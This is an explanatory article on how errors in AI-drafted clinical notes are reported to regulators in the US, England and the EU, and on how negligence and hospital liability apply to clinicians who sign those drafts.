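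VA leaders made such a decision deliberately. One told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the user's responsibility. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools compose new text. The VA required testing and continued monitoring for the AI scribe it was piloting but not for the chat tools, although most of the clinical prompts staff had shared were for tasks similar to the scribe's.

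Ontario's doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note, and the province's Auditor General recommended requiring vendors to add this step. It would leave a useful record of who claimed to have reviewed the text and when. However, it would not give doctors more time to read, and they could still tick the box without reading. On its own, it is a weak safeguard that mainly makes it easier to blame the doctor later.

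### What patient safety organizations can keep private

Staff may be reluctant to describe such failures candidly if a patient's lawyer could read what they say. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 addresses this by protecting "patient safety work product", the material a provider prepares for a patient safety organization. According to the University of California's Office of the President, this material is privileged from discovery and from use as evidence in state and federal proceedings. There are narrow exceptions, including one for some criminal cases.

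The privilege covers the hospital's analysis but not the facts behind it, and the same distinction would usually apply in a case involving an AI draft.

| Material | Privileged? |
|---|---|
| Root cause analysis prepared for, and reported to, a patient safety organization | Yes |
| The review team's deliberations within that process | Yes |
| Signed record | No |
| Audio, transcript, draft and audit log created in ordinary care | No |
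| What the doctor remembers of the visit | No |

A hospital therefore can't make a transcript privileged by attaching a copy to its report. An injured patient can seek the original through the courts, if it still exists, but generally can't obtain the hospital's analysis of what went wrong.

The same protection keeps the analysis from other hospitals and the public. If a team finds that a popular scribe regularly omits what patients say about stopping a medicine, the Act allows the hospital to tell its patient safety organization, which may pass on the lesson without identifying anyone. The Act doesn't require either to publish it. The hospital can still send the vendor the faulty draft and the transcript, subject to privacy law, because these exist outside the privileged review.

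Some of the data go into a network of national databases. AHRQ's *The PSO Privacy Protection Center* describes a center that helps patient safety organizations remove identifying information first. Researchers can use the databases to learn that a type of event is common, but not what part AI played if the original report omitted it. Because the identifying details are gone, they also can't go back to the hospital for the draft.

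The limits on sharing are in dispute. A federal proposal would add adverse events to the standard set of data that record systems exchange. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Draft of USCDI Version 7 Includes Adverse Events Data Class*, supporters argue that everyone caring for a patient should know about earlier adverse events. The Alliance for Quality Improvement and Patient Safety (AQIPS), which represents patient safety organizations, argues against the proposal in a letter to the government, *Draft USCDI+ and USCDI v7, Data Class and Data Elements* (2026), saying that these data are categorically excluded from such exchange. In the invented case, exchanging the data could alert the family doctor's clinic to the stroke, but staff may report less if they expect their reports to be shared with the chart.

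The main US guidance on reporting AI events favors confidentiality. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, written in 2025 by the accreditor Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recommends that hospitals treat harm and near misses involving AI like other patient safety events. Hospitals should record these events in their internal systems and, where appropriate, send de-identified details to a patient safety organization or similar body. CHAI is also planning its own registry. 24x7 reports that Joint Commission has since turned the guidance into a voluntary certification.

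One reason given in the guidance for preferring voluntary reporting is that it avoids regulation that might hold back innovation. CHAI developed its recommendations with hospitals, patient groups and technology companies, and the companies have an interest in avoiding such regulation. The guidance advises periodic checks for tools that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks" and more frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions. AI drafts belong in both groups, since a discharge summary is documentation that the next doctor uses to decide on treatment. A hospital that classed its AI scribe only as a documentation tool could therefore follow the guidance and still check it too rarely.

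Hospitals can also report incidents to the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, which expanded its Problem Reporting Network in August 2026 to cover errors and near misses involving AI. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, notes that healthcare had no central way to track incorrect AI output or count how often it reaches patients. The network can bring together similar cases from different hospitals, but someone must first recognize that AI was involved and report the case.

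## Deciding whether to report to a medical device regulator

US law probably doesn't require a device report for most incidents involving AI drafts, because software that only drafts documents is usually not a medical device. Hospitals usually keep the findings of an internal review private, but the US regulator, the FDA, publishes the device reports it receives in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

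Whether someone in the US has to report depends on three questions, in this order:

1. Is the software legally a device?
2. Is the person or organization that knows about the event one that has to report?
3. Did the device cause or contribute to a death or serious injury, or malfunction in a way that could do so?

### Whether the software is a device

Under US law, whether a product is a medical device depends mostly on what its maker intends it for. Software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease can be a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition, and three of these exclusions matter for AI drafts.

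| Excluded software | Main condition | Drafting function that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative support for a healthcare facility | It handles tasks such as billing and scheduling | Suggested billing codes |
| Electronic patient records | It is not meant to interpret or analyze records for diagnosis or treatment | Visit notes, discharge summaries and letters |
| Support for clinical decisions | A health professional can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software | Suggested diagnoses or tests shown beside the note |

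Congress wrote the records exclusion for software that does the job of a paper chart. A generative model does more, because it keeps some parts of a conversation and omits others. This could count as analyzing the patient's information, but the software loses the exclusion only if the analysis is meant for diagnosis or treatment. Scribe vendors generally present their products as documentation tools. The FDA's 2022 policy on software functions also lists audio recording and note-taking among the general-purpose functions that are not devices. The agency wrote that list before generative scribes were common, so a clinic can conclude only that its scribe is probably not a device.

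Adding a feature to an AI scribe can change whether device rules apply. If a scribe starts suggesting diagnoses, that feature has to meet the conditions for decision support. The FDA relaxed its approach to such software in January 2026. It now generally does not intend to enforce device rules merely because the software offers one recommendation instead of several, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the doctor can still review the basis for it. When a product combines device and non-device functions, the FDA regulates the device function. A hospital therefore needs to know which product and which function produced the error.

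A clinic can ask the vendor for its statement of intended use and search the FDA's public listings for the product, but reliable answers may be hard to get. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint about scribes available to UK clinicians, warns that clinicians may struggle to verify which products are registered as devices. Access to 51 of the tools (42%) required contacting the vendor or arranging a demonstration.

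The Cures Act lets the FDA bring excluded records or decision-support software back under device rules if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The agency would need evidence of harm to make that finding, but nobody is required to file device reports about excluded software, so the exclusion cuts off one of the main sources of that evidence.

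### Who has to report, and by when

The FDA's reporting rules, 21 CFR Part 803, apply to manufacturers, importers and "device user facilities". User facilities include hospitals, nursing homes, outpatient surgery centers, and other outpatient diagnostic or treatment facilities. They do not include physicians' offices, even large group practices, so the family doctor in the invented case would have no duty to report her scribe, even if it were a device and her patient had died.

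| Who knows about the event | Event | Who must receive a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause or contribute to either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Reportable event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 work days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
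| Hospital or other user facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Malfunction without death or serious injury | Nobody | None |
| Physician's office | Any event | Nobody | None |

The FDA can also ask a manufacturer in writing for five-day reports on a particular kind of event. Importers have similar duties to manufacturers. User facilities that have filed reports send the FDA an annual summary.

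An injury is serious if it is life-threatening, causes permanent damage or impairment, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent it. The hospital's ten days start when its medical staff have information that reasonably suggests a reportable event, not when a review is complete. A root cause analysis that takes the 45 business days the Joint Commission allows would finish long after the device report was due.

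The test for contribution is easier to meet than the but-for test. A hospital has to report if the device *may* have been a factor in the death or serious injury. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists the possible factors under the FDA's rules, including poor design, inadequate labeling and user error. A doctor's failure to correct a draft would therefore not excuse the hospital from reporting the device that produced it.

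Filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm. Federal law generally keeps a hospital's device report out of evidence in lawsuits between private parties, unless the hospital knew the report was false. Fear of a malpractice suit is therefore a weak reason not to file.

### A clinic, a hospital and a chatbot

The next table shows how the rules apply to three uses of AI. In the middle row, we assume that the software is a device and that the patient suffered a serious injury.

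| | AI scribe in a family doctor's office | AI scribe in a hospital | General chatbot a doctor uses to draft a referral letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a device? | Probably not, if it only drafts notes | Probably not, but a feature that suggests diagnoses could be | Probably not, unless its developer promotes it for diagnosis or treatment |
| If it were, who would have to report? | The manufacturer | The hospital, to the manufacturer, and then the manufacturer, to the FDA | The developer, and the hospital if the doctor worked there |
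| What can staff do without a duty to report? | Tell the vendor and file a voluntary report with the FDA | File an incident report, tell the vendor, and report voluntarily | Tell the developer, and file an incident report if they work in a hospital |

The blood thinner case shows how the rules could fail even if AI scribes were devices. The woman's stroke would count as a serious injury, which the hospital would have to report but the clinic would not. The hospital's duty would apply even though the clinic had used the scribe, because the rules cover serious injuries to a hospital's own patients and information "from any source". But the hospital would probably not know that a scribe had drafted the note.

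Near misses are even less likely to reach the FDA. In the version of the tacrolimus example where the pharmacist refuses the refill, nobody is hurt, so the hospital has no duty to report. The scribe's manufacturer would have to report only if the scribe were a device, the company learned of the error, and a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm. An order to continue a drug that a doctor has stopped could plausibly meet that last condition, but the company probably won't hear of the case unless someone at the hospital tells it.

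A general chatbot falls furthest outside the device rules because the FDA looks mainly at the developer's intentions. A doctor who pastes old notes into one and asks for a referral letter does not turn it into a device. The same reasoning probably covers most of the note-writing prompts that VA staff shared for their general-purpose chat tools. A chatbot's letter could still injure a patient as badly as one drafted by a specialized product.

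### What the FDA's database contains

MAUDE would be a poor source for investigating AI drafts even if more people reported them. Babic and colleagues searched it for reports from 2010 to 2023 about AI devices the FDA had cleared, and linked 943 reports to a set of 823 devices. They found that these reports were missing more information than reports about medical devices generally.

| Information | Missing from AI device reports | Missing from device reports generally |
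|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the paper's own counts (610 of 943) give 65%. Either way, a researcher often can't tell whether a clinician, patient or company employee described the problem, and can never tell where it happened.

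Most of the reports concern a few products. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table suggests less concentration, because the four most-reported product categories cover 776 reports, or 82%. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, account for 594. A large count may mean only that a company reports diligently or has many users. MAUDE does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

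The outcome labels can mislead too. Of the 943 reports, 857 were classed as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but the reports indicate no link between the deaths and the monitor. In another case, an analysis of a patient's heart wrongly came back negative, and the patient later needed urgent care. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst. Conversely, both reports about a hospital monitoring system were classed as malfunctions, although in each case the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

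The written descriptions in reports do not always show whether the AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. It judged that 108 (25.2%) potentially involved the AI and that 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. A report that an AI-drafted note "was wrong" would belong in that last group unless it included the draft and the transcript.

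*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found reports for only 36 of 691 FDA-cleared AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 14 of those 36, compared with 26 of the other 655. A report was therefore a strong warning sign, but most of the recalled devices had none.

A larger study of recalls found a similar pattern. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024 and also searched safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, half of them within about 15 months of authorization. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no matching report in MAUDE and no European notice. They matched records by company and product name, so they may have missed some reports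 or notices. Companies can also discover faults through their own testing, so a recall without a report does not prove that users failed to report harm.

Problems with how people used the device were the most common type among the recalled products, affecting 12, followed by software problems (11) and incorrect output (10). After adjustment, devices with a reported usage problem had about 3.3 times the recall rate of others, though the plausible range was from just under 1 to almost 11. The devices include scanners and implants as well as software, so the figures are weak direct evidence about AI scribes. But they show that regulators' categories can cover failures that depend on the user. If a company expects doctors to correct its drafts and many don't, that is arguably a usage problem with the product as well as separate lapses by doctors.

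### Why "malfunction" fits generated text badly

Under the FDA's rules, a device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise fails to perform as intended. This definition is easy to apply to a pump that delivers twice the programmed dose, but harder to apply to an AI scribe whose vendor warns that drafts may contain errors and that a clinician must check them. If a draft omits a stopped medicine, the vendor could say that the product performed as described. The patient's doctor could reasonably reply that it did not perform as intended, because buyers expect a scribe to include such information.

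Babic and colleagues describe a related problem with predictions. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, that alone does not show a malfunction, because the prediction also implied a 20% chance of this outcome. But if the software gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong. The fault is visible only across the group, but reporting forms cover one event.

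The same can happen with an AI scribe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product lists a stopped drug as current in 1 of every 1,000 drafts, and an update raises this to 3 in 1,000. A doctor who signs 200 notes would expect 0.2 such errors a month before the update and 0.6 after, if those 200 notes are a month's work. Even if she caught every error, she would have little reason to suspect a change, and she could report only single errors that look like ordinary slips. A vendor that checked 10,000 drafts from each version against their transcripts would expect to find about 10 errors before the update and 30 after, and could report that the error rate had tripled.

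Some failures go unreported because the people who notice them don't see them as malfunctions. Babic and colleagues give the example of emergency doctors who find a decision-support tool useless and ignore it. Neither the regulator nor other hospitals then learn that the tool doesn't work.

To catch such problems, Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send regulators quarterly updates when they learn of relevant changes, such as significantly updated training data or use with a different group of patients. For an AI scribe, a useful update would also include the model version and error rates from a fixed audit. The companies would have to do this work, but they can compare drafts from many clinics, which a single hospital can't do.

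The FDA has been considering how to regulate generative AI since at least 2024, when Troy Tazbaz, then its head of digital health, asked at an advisory meeting whether the technology needed different evaluation frameworks or guidance (FDA, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, 2024). The review was still under way in October 2026, when US and UK officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston (RAPS, *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*). For now, anyone filing a device report has to use the existing categories, so the written description should give the exact wrong words, the correct information and the software version.

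### How England changed its position

In 2025, English health authorities treated most AI scribes as likely medical devices. NHS England advised in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* that software that only transcribed speech was probably not a device, but software that used generative AI to summarize that speech "likely would qualify". A supplier needed at least Class I registration, the lowest level, to join the national list of scribe suppliers.

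The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs the Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of problems with medicines and devices. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*, from about August 2025, reports that the agency urged general practitioners to use only registered scribes and to report every suspected inaccuracy. The scheme's definition of an incident is much broader than the FDA's test of serious injury. It includes events that almost caused an injury, or that affected the treatment or diagnosis someone could receive.

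Even so, the MHRA found no reports about AI scribes when it searched the scheme's database. One reason may be that doctors see no need to report mistakes they catch when checking a draft. In a comment under Pulse's article, Dylan Summers wrote that he wouldn't report himself for a mistake he noticed in his own first draft, and asked why AI should be different. One difference is that many other doctors may use the same software, so a mistake he corrects could reach patients elsewhere.

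The MHRA then took a narrower view of which products are devices. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on July 29, 2026, bases the decision on the manufacturer's intended purpose.

| Product | Device in Great Britain? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary from the record for a clinician to review | No |
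| Suggests clinical codes that match terms used in the consultation | No |
| Only summarizes, but its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| Summarizes and offers "generated insights" with suggested diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Saves notes without review and orders follow-up tests by itself | Yes |

Two products with identical functions can therefore differ in regulatory status because they are advertised differently. A general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" doesn't help a manufacturer that makes medical claims elsewhere. An unintended output doesn't necessarily change a product's purpose, so an AI scribe meant to summarize would not become a medical device just because it invented a diagnosis.

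The Next Web reports that 27 AI scribes were in use in England by August 2026 and that the MHRA had not classified scribes as medical devices. The claim about classification is too broad, because a scribe that suggests diagnoses is a medical device under the MHRA's guidance.

The change matters for reporting because device status obliges a manufacturer to monitor its product after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, according to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*. The vendor of a scribe that only summarizes no longer has those duties under device law. Doctors may also decide that the Yellow Card scheme does not apply to such a scribe. Essex LMC's *GPCE Guidance on the use of AI enabled ambient scribing products* (2025), advice for local general practices, recommended the scheme for "technologies that are medical devices". Many clinicians did not know that the scheme covers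 AI devices, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, a law firm's summary of evidence to a national commission.

The Learn from Patient Safety Events service, the NHS's national system for recording safety events in England, is the natural place to report a wrong AI draft because staff can use it whether or not the product is a device. Like a hospital's own reporting system, it works only if staff suspect that AI was involved. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent to NHS organizations with the new guidance, tells boards to make sure that incident reporting arrangements are "clear and understood", but does not specify which system staff should use for an AI scribe.

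### What patients in England noticed

Few patients know when to look for errors in AI-drafted notes. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April. Of the 2,795 with an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were unaware of an AI scribe being used. Some of their clinicians probably weren't using one, so the poll doesn't show how many patients weren't told when one was used. About four in five wanted clinicians to tell them and ask for consent before using one.

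Healthwatch England also collected 44 accounts from people who chose to send them in. In several, a patient had noticed an error that the health professional had missed. One patient, also a health professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary, and staff said it was a typo. A person with a communication disability said the notes did not reflect what they had meant to say. The Next Web gives further examples, including a scribe that replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one and a summary that left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine.

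These accounts are good evidence that errors reach patients' records, but they can't show how often. Healthwatch England recommends that regulators agree on how staff should check summaries and tell patients where to report problems. A contact point like this could help an investigator, because the patient is often the only other person who knows what was said.

England's national safety investigator, HSSIB, has opened an investigation into AI scribes in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). The MHRA set up that commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. HTN reports that the commission recommended regular performance reports for AI devices and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme. The government has accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led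 AI Commission* (2026). But performance reports limited to devices would still not cover scribes that only summarize.

### Reporting under the EU's rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether a product is a medical device also depends on its intended purpose, so general-purpose software does not become a device just because a hospital uses it. The MHRA's guidance covers only Great Britain, while EU device rules apply in Northern Ireland. A vendor selling the same AI scribe in London and Belfast therefore needs to check it against both sets of rules.

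In the EU, if a scribe is a device, its manufacturer must report serious incidents to the national authority. The usual deadline is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Serious incidents include events that led, or might have led, to a temporary serious decline in health. The tacrolimus near miss might therefore qualify even though the pharmacist prevented any harm. Member states must encourage health professionals and patients to report, but national law determines whether a hospital has to.

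The EU regulation also deals with part of the "malfunction" problem. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of a product's benefits and risks. In principle, this could cover an AI scribe whose rate of medication errors tripled after an update, even if none of the errors seriously hurt anyone. But the manufacturer would first have to measure the rate, because it can't detect an increase from the few errors that clinicians report.

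European safety notices are also useful to hospitals elsewhere. Manufacturers issue them to explain corrective action, and national regulators publish them. In Ren's study, seven of the 25 devices that appeared only in the European notices had been recalled, compared with six of the 36 that appeared only in MAUDE. The numbers are small, but a US hospital investigating a device sold in both markets has reason to search both sources. The EU's AI Act adds a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems.

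### Whether AI scribes should count as devices

The Royal College of Physicians argues in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that AI scribes should be treated as medical devices because they select what is important enough to include in a summary, and the next clinician may base a diagnosis or treatment on that summary. The College calls them "inference machines" and says the MHRA's approach could weaken oversight. It also expects clinicians and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility for harm if scribes are not regulated as devices.

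Evidence from Australia supports the concern about relying on a manufacturer's description. *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Australia's regulator examined 12 scribes and found that eight had functions that met its definition of a device. None of the suppliers had registered their software as a device, and they relied on standard disclaimers instead.

The MHRA reasons that a product does not become a device just because doctors find its output useful. It compares a scribe to software that summarizes a meeting of clinical experts, which may affect their decisions without being intended to diagnose anyone. A practical argument for this position is that if every tool that helped to write a clinical document were a device, the rules might extend to ordinary dictation software and word processors, and regulators would have less time for products that recommend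 treatment. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the technology trade association techUK welcomed the clarity of the new guidance.

Tim Cooper, a general practitioner and clinical director at the scribe company Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not regulation. His company has an interest in lighter rules. Training may help, but it would have to make clinicians much better at reviewing drafts than the physicians in the Baltimore–Washington simulation were. The College could fairly raise the same objection to the MHRA's exemption, which assumes a clinician will review each draft.

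But classifying scribes as devices would not solve the problem by itself. A Class I manufacturer does not need certification from an outside body, so England's earlier, stricter rule did not guarantee that anyone independent had tested a scribe's accuracy. The 2025 Yellow Card search found no reports about scribes while that rule was in force, and reports in the FDA's database may contain little information even about a product that is clearly a device.

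The strongest reason to regulate AI scribes as medical devices is that vendors would have to monitor their products and report what they find. Lawmakers could impose that duty without applying the rest of the device rules to every scribe.

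## Judging a negligence claim against the clinician or hospital

A patient harmed by an error in an AI draft can sue for negligence, whether or not anyone reported the event to a regulator. State law governs most malpractice claims in the US, so the rules vary, but Unutzer lists four elements a patient must typically prove. The table applies them to the invented case in which a family doctor signed a note that wrongly listed a blood thinner as current.

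| Element | What the patient has to prove | The woman who had a stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant owed her care | Easy to show, because the family doctor and the hospital doctor both treated her |
| Breach | The defendant fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful clinician would have done | Open to dispute. The family doctor signed a false entry, and the hospital doctor didn't ask what she was taking |
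| Causation | The breach probably caused the injury | Open to dispute. The hospital might have kept her off the drug anyway because of her fall |
| Damage | She suffered a harm that the law compensates | Easy to show, if the stroke left her disabled |

A patient harmed by an error in an AI-drafted document can rely on existing negligence law. According to Unutzer, courts have long held that physicians have a duty to prepare competent records, and have found causation where a documentation failure led to unnecessary or wrong-site surgery.

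She is less likely to win by arguing that the doctor should have told her about the scribe. Gerke and Simon conclude that the law of informed consent probably doesn't require this, because a scribe isn't a treatment and plays no part in the doctor's decisions. Laws on recording conversations are a separate matter. California requires clinics to disclose that AI wrote a clinical message to a patient, unless a physician has read and reviewed it. A doctor there who sends an AI-drafted reply without reading it or including the disclosure could break that rule as well as being careless.

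### What careful review requires

Breach will often be the hardest element to settle. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, reports that the physician who signs an AI-drafted note carries the liability in nearly every scenario. Some commentators base this on the "captain of the ship" doctrine, which courts developed for surgeons in charge of an operating room and many states have since abandoned. The signature makes it hard for a doctor to blame the software, but the patient still has to show that a reasonably careful doctor would have caught the error. That is hardest to show when the draft left something out.

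A doctor who missed an omission could point to the Baltimore–Washington simulation, in which most physicians missed each planted error, and argue that a reasonable doctor might have missed this one too. But courts don't always accept common practice as careful practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though tug owners generally didn't provide radios. Malpractice law traditionally gave more weight to professional custom, but according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), it has moved in the same direction. An expert witness for the patient could therefore concede that most doctors skim their drafts and still argue that a competent doctor would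 not skim them.

The patient may have a better argument that the doctor was careless in leaving a whole day's notes until the evening than in missing one remark in the last of them.

Careful review also takes up much of the time the software is supposed to save. Shryock cites an April 2026 study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, in which those who adopted scribes saved about 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. A physician quoted in AMA's *Using health AI in the exam room* says that reviewing a day's notes may take 15 minutes. For 26 patients, that is about 35 seconds a note, far less than the 4.5 minutes clinicians needed on average to edit drafts in simulations. The 16-minute saving probably already accounts for whatever review those clinicians did, so closer reading would reduce it further.

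A doctor can't excuse an unread note by saying that the hospital bought the AI scribe to save time. Ticking a box marked "note reviewed" wouldn't help much either, because lawyers increasingly regard a single click as weak evidence of review. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), doubts that he would give a fiftieth note his full attention after 49 perfect ones. UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a doctor has read a note before signing it.

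### Disclaimers and refusing to use AI

Lembitz, writing for the malpractice insurer COPIC in *Virtual Scribing*, says that disclaimers such as "drafted by AI, may contain errors" offer doctors no real protection and may increase liability. Lawyers gave the same advice about voice recognition software, because a disclaimer showed that the doctor knew about the errors and had not fixed them. "AI generated but not read" would be worse, since the doctor would be admitting in writing to skipping the review.

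Lembitz considers it good practice to state plainly that AI helped to draft the note, but such a statement doesn't reduce the signer's duty to check the text.

A doctor who refuses to use an AI scribe is probably not currently negligent. A patient would have to show that reasonably careful doctors use one and that it would have prevented the error. Human notes scored higher than AI notes in the largest comparison of scribe products, so the doctor would have a good defense. Wachter told Shryock's magazine that scribes have "almost become an expectation of practice" at UCSF, where about 70% of physicians use one. He was describing what doctors expect of their employer, which is weak evidence of what patients need. If research showed that scribes prevented harm, refusing to use one could become negligent, and under the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* a court could reach that conclusion before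 every clinic had one.

### Delayed diagnosis and loss of chance

A patient normally has to prove that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. This is difficult when a note delays the diagnosis of a disease that would probably have killed the patient anyway.

Suppose a woman tells her clinician about blood in her stool, and the AI-drafted note omits it. A colleague of the clinician reads the note at her next visit and doesn't order a test. Doctors find bowel cancer nine months later, and she dies. Suppose also that prompt diagnosis would have given her a 40% chance of survival, and the delay cut it to 25%. She would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, so under the traditional rule her family recovers nothing for her death.

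Some states instead treat the lost chance of survival as a harm in itself. The highest court in Massachusetts adopted this approach in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a case about a missed stomach cancer. The calculation is:

Damages = full damages for the death × (chance before the breach − chance after it)

If full damages would be $1 million, the family receives $1,000,000 × (0.40 − 0.25) = $150,000. The same omission could lead to a payment in Boston but not in Houston, because Texas is among the states that reject the doctrine.

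Even where the doctrine applies, the family has to show that the note caused the delay. A claim based on a note usually has more steps than one about a surgeon's slip, because somebody has to read the note and act on it. In the earlier example of the omitted chest pain, 62.5% of the doctors who didn't order an ECG would have ordered one after reading a correct note. Suppose an ECG would then have prevented the injury 60% of the time. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that a correct note would have prevented the injury is 0.625 × 0.60, or 37.5%.

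### When the hospital is liable

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. If the doctor is an independent contractor, the patient may have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own. This kind of claim still requires a careless clinician, so if a careful doctor would also have missed the omission, it fails along with the claim against the doctor.

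The patient can also argue that the hospital itself was careless. Courts in many states have accepted such claims since *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), in which the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital for its own failures in overseeing a patient's care. No court appears to have applied this reasoning to an AI scribe, but a patient's lawyer would probably examine these decisions:

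| Hospital's decision | Evidence the lawyer would look for |
|---|---|
| Choice of product | Whether the hospital ran a pilot, and how much weight it gave to accuracy |
| Training | Whether staff learned which errors the product tends to make, and had new training after updates |
| Workload | Whether managers filled the time saved with extra appointments |
| Monitoring | Whether anyone audited drafts after the pilot, and what managers did about complaints |

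A purchasing record like Ontario's, which gave accuracy little weight, would help the patient's claim against the hospital. Complaints that managers ignored would help more, because they would show that the hospital knew of the problem. Hospitals therefore have an incentive not to ask clinicians about errors, though a hospital that never asked would have to explain why it didn't monitor the product.

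Sarah Matt, a physician whom Shryock interviewed, points out that many clinicians had no say in whether to install a scribe, but she still holds them responsible for what they sign. A jury could agree with her and also find the hospital negligent for choosing badly. In many states, the jury would then assign each defendant a percentage of the fault.

### Juno v. Thomas Hospital

The nearest precedents involve notes that doctors dictated and other people typed. In the best-known case, an Alabama jury awarded $140 million in 2012 after a transcription error led to a fatal insulin overdose.

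Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old woman with diabetes, was a patient at Thomas Hospital in Fairhope. *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal* (Rubin, Russell and Cohn) explains that her physician dictated a discharge summary prescribing 8 units of Levemir, a long-acting insulin. The typed version gave the dose as 80 units. A nurse preparing orders for a rehabilitation facility couldn't get the original medication form because the records department was scanning it, so she copied the dose from the unsigned transcript. She wrote it on a form that already had the physician's signature, so it looked like a valid order. Staff at the facility gave Juno 80 units, and she died in March 2008.

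The hospital had outsourced its transcription to a US company, which passed the work to two companies in India. Juno's estate sued the hospital and all three companies, and the jury found every one of them negligent. According to Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards*, the jury awarded double the $70 million that the family's lawyer, Skip Finkbohner, had suggested. Associated Press' *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012) reported that the hospital called the verdict excessive and planned to appeal. The hospital and most of the other defendants later settled confidentially.

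Alabama allows only punitive damages for wrongful death, so the $140 million reflects how badly the jury thought the defendants behaved, not what the family lost. Jurors heard that the hospital saved about two cents per line of text by outsourcing, and that the Indian companies tolerated more errors than US standards allowed. A hospital that chose a less accurate AI scribe because it was cheaper could face a similar argument.

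The case resembles a claim over an AI draft in several ways, but review by the physician is an important difference.

| | Juno's discharge summary | An AI-drafted discharge summary |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the service | The hospital | Usually the hospital |
| Source of the error | A transcriptionist misheard or mistyped the dose | Speech recognition or the language model |
| Physician's review | None before the nurse used the transcript | The physician is supposed to read and correct the draft |
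| Signature | Already on the form when the nurse added the dose | Added to the text after review |
| Who relied on the text | Staff at another facility | Often staff at another facility |

The physician whose signature was on the order was not one of the four defendants, so liability doesn't always fall on the person whose signature appears. But hospitals can't count on the same outcome with AI drafts, or expect juries to blame them less, because a physician who signs a draft has had a chance to correct it. A hospital would probably argue that this makes the error the physician's.

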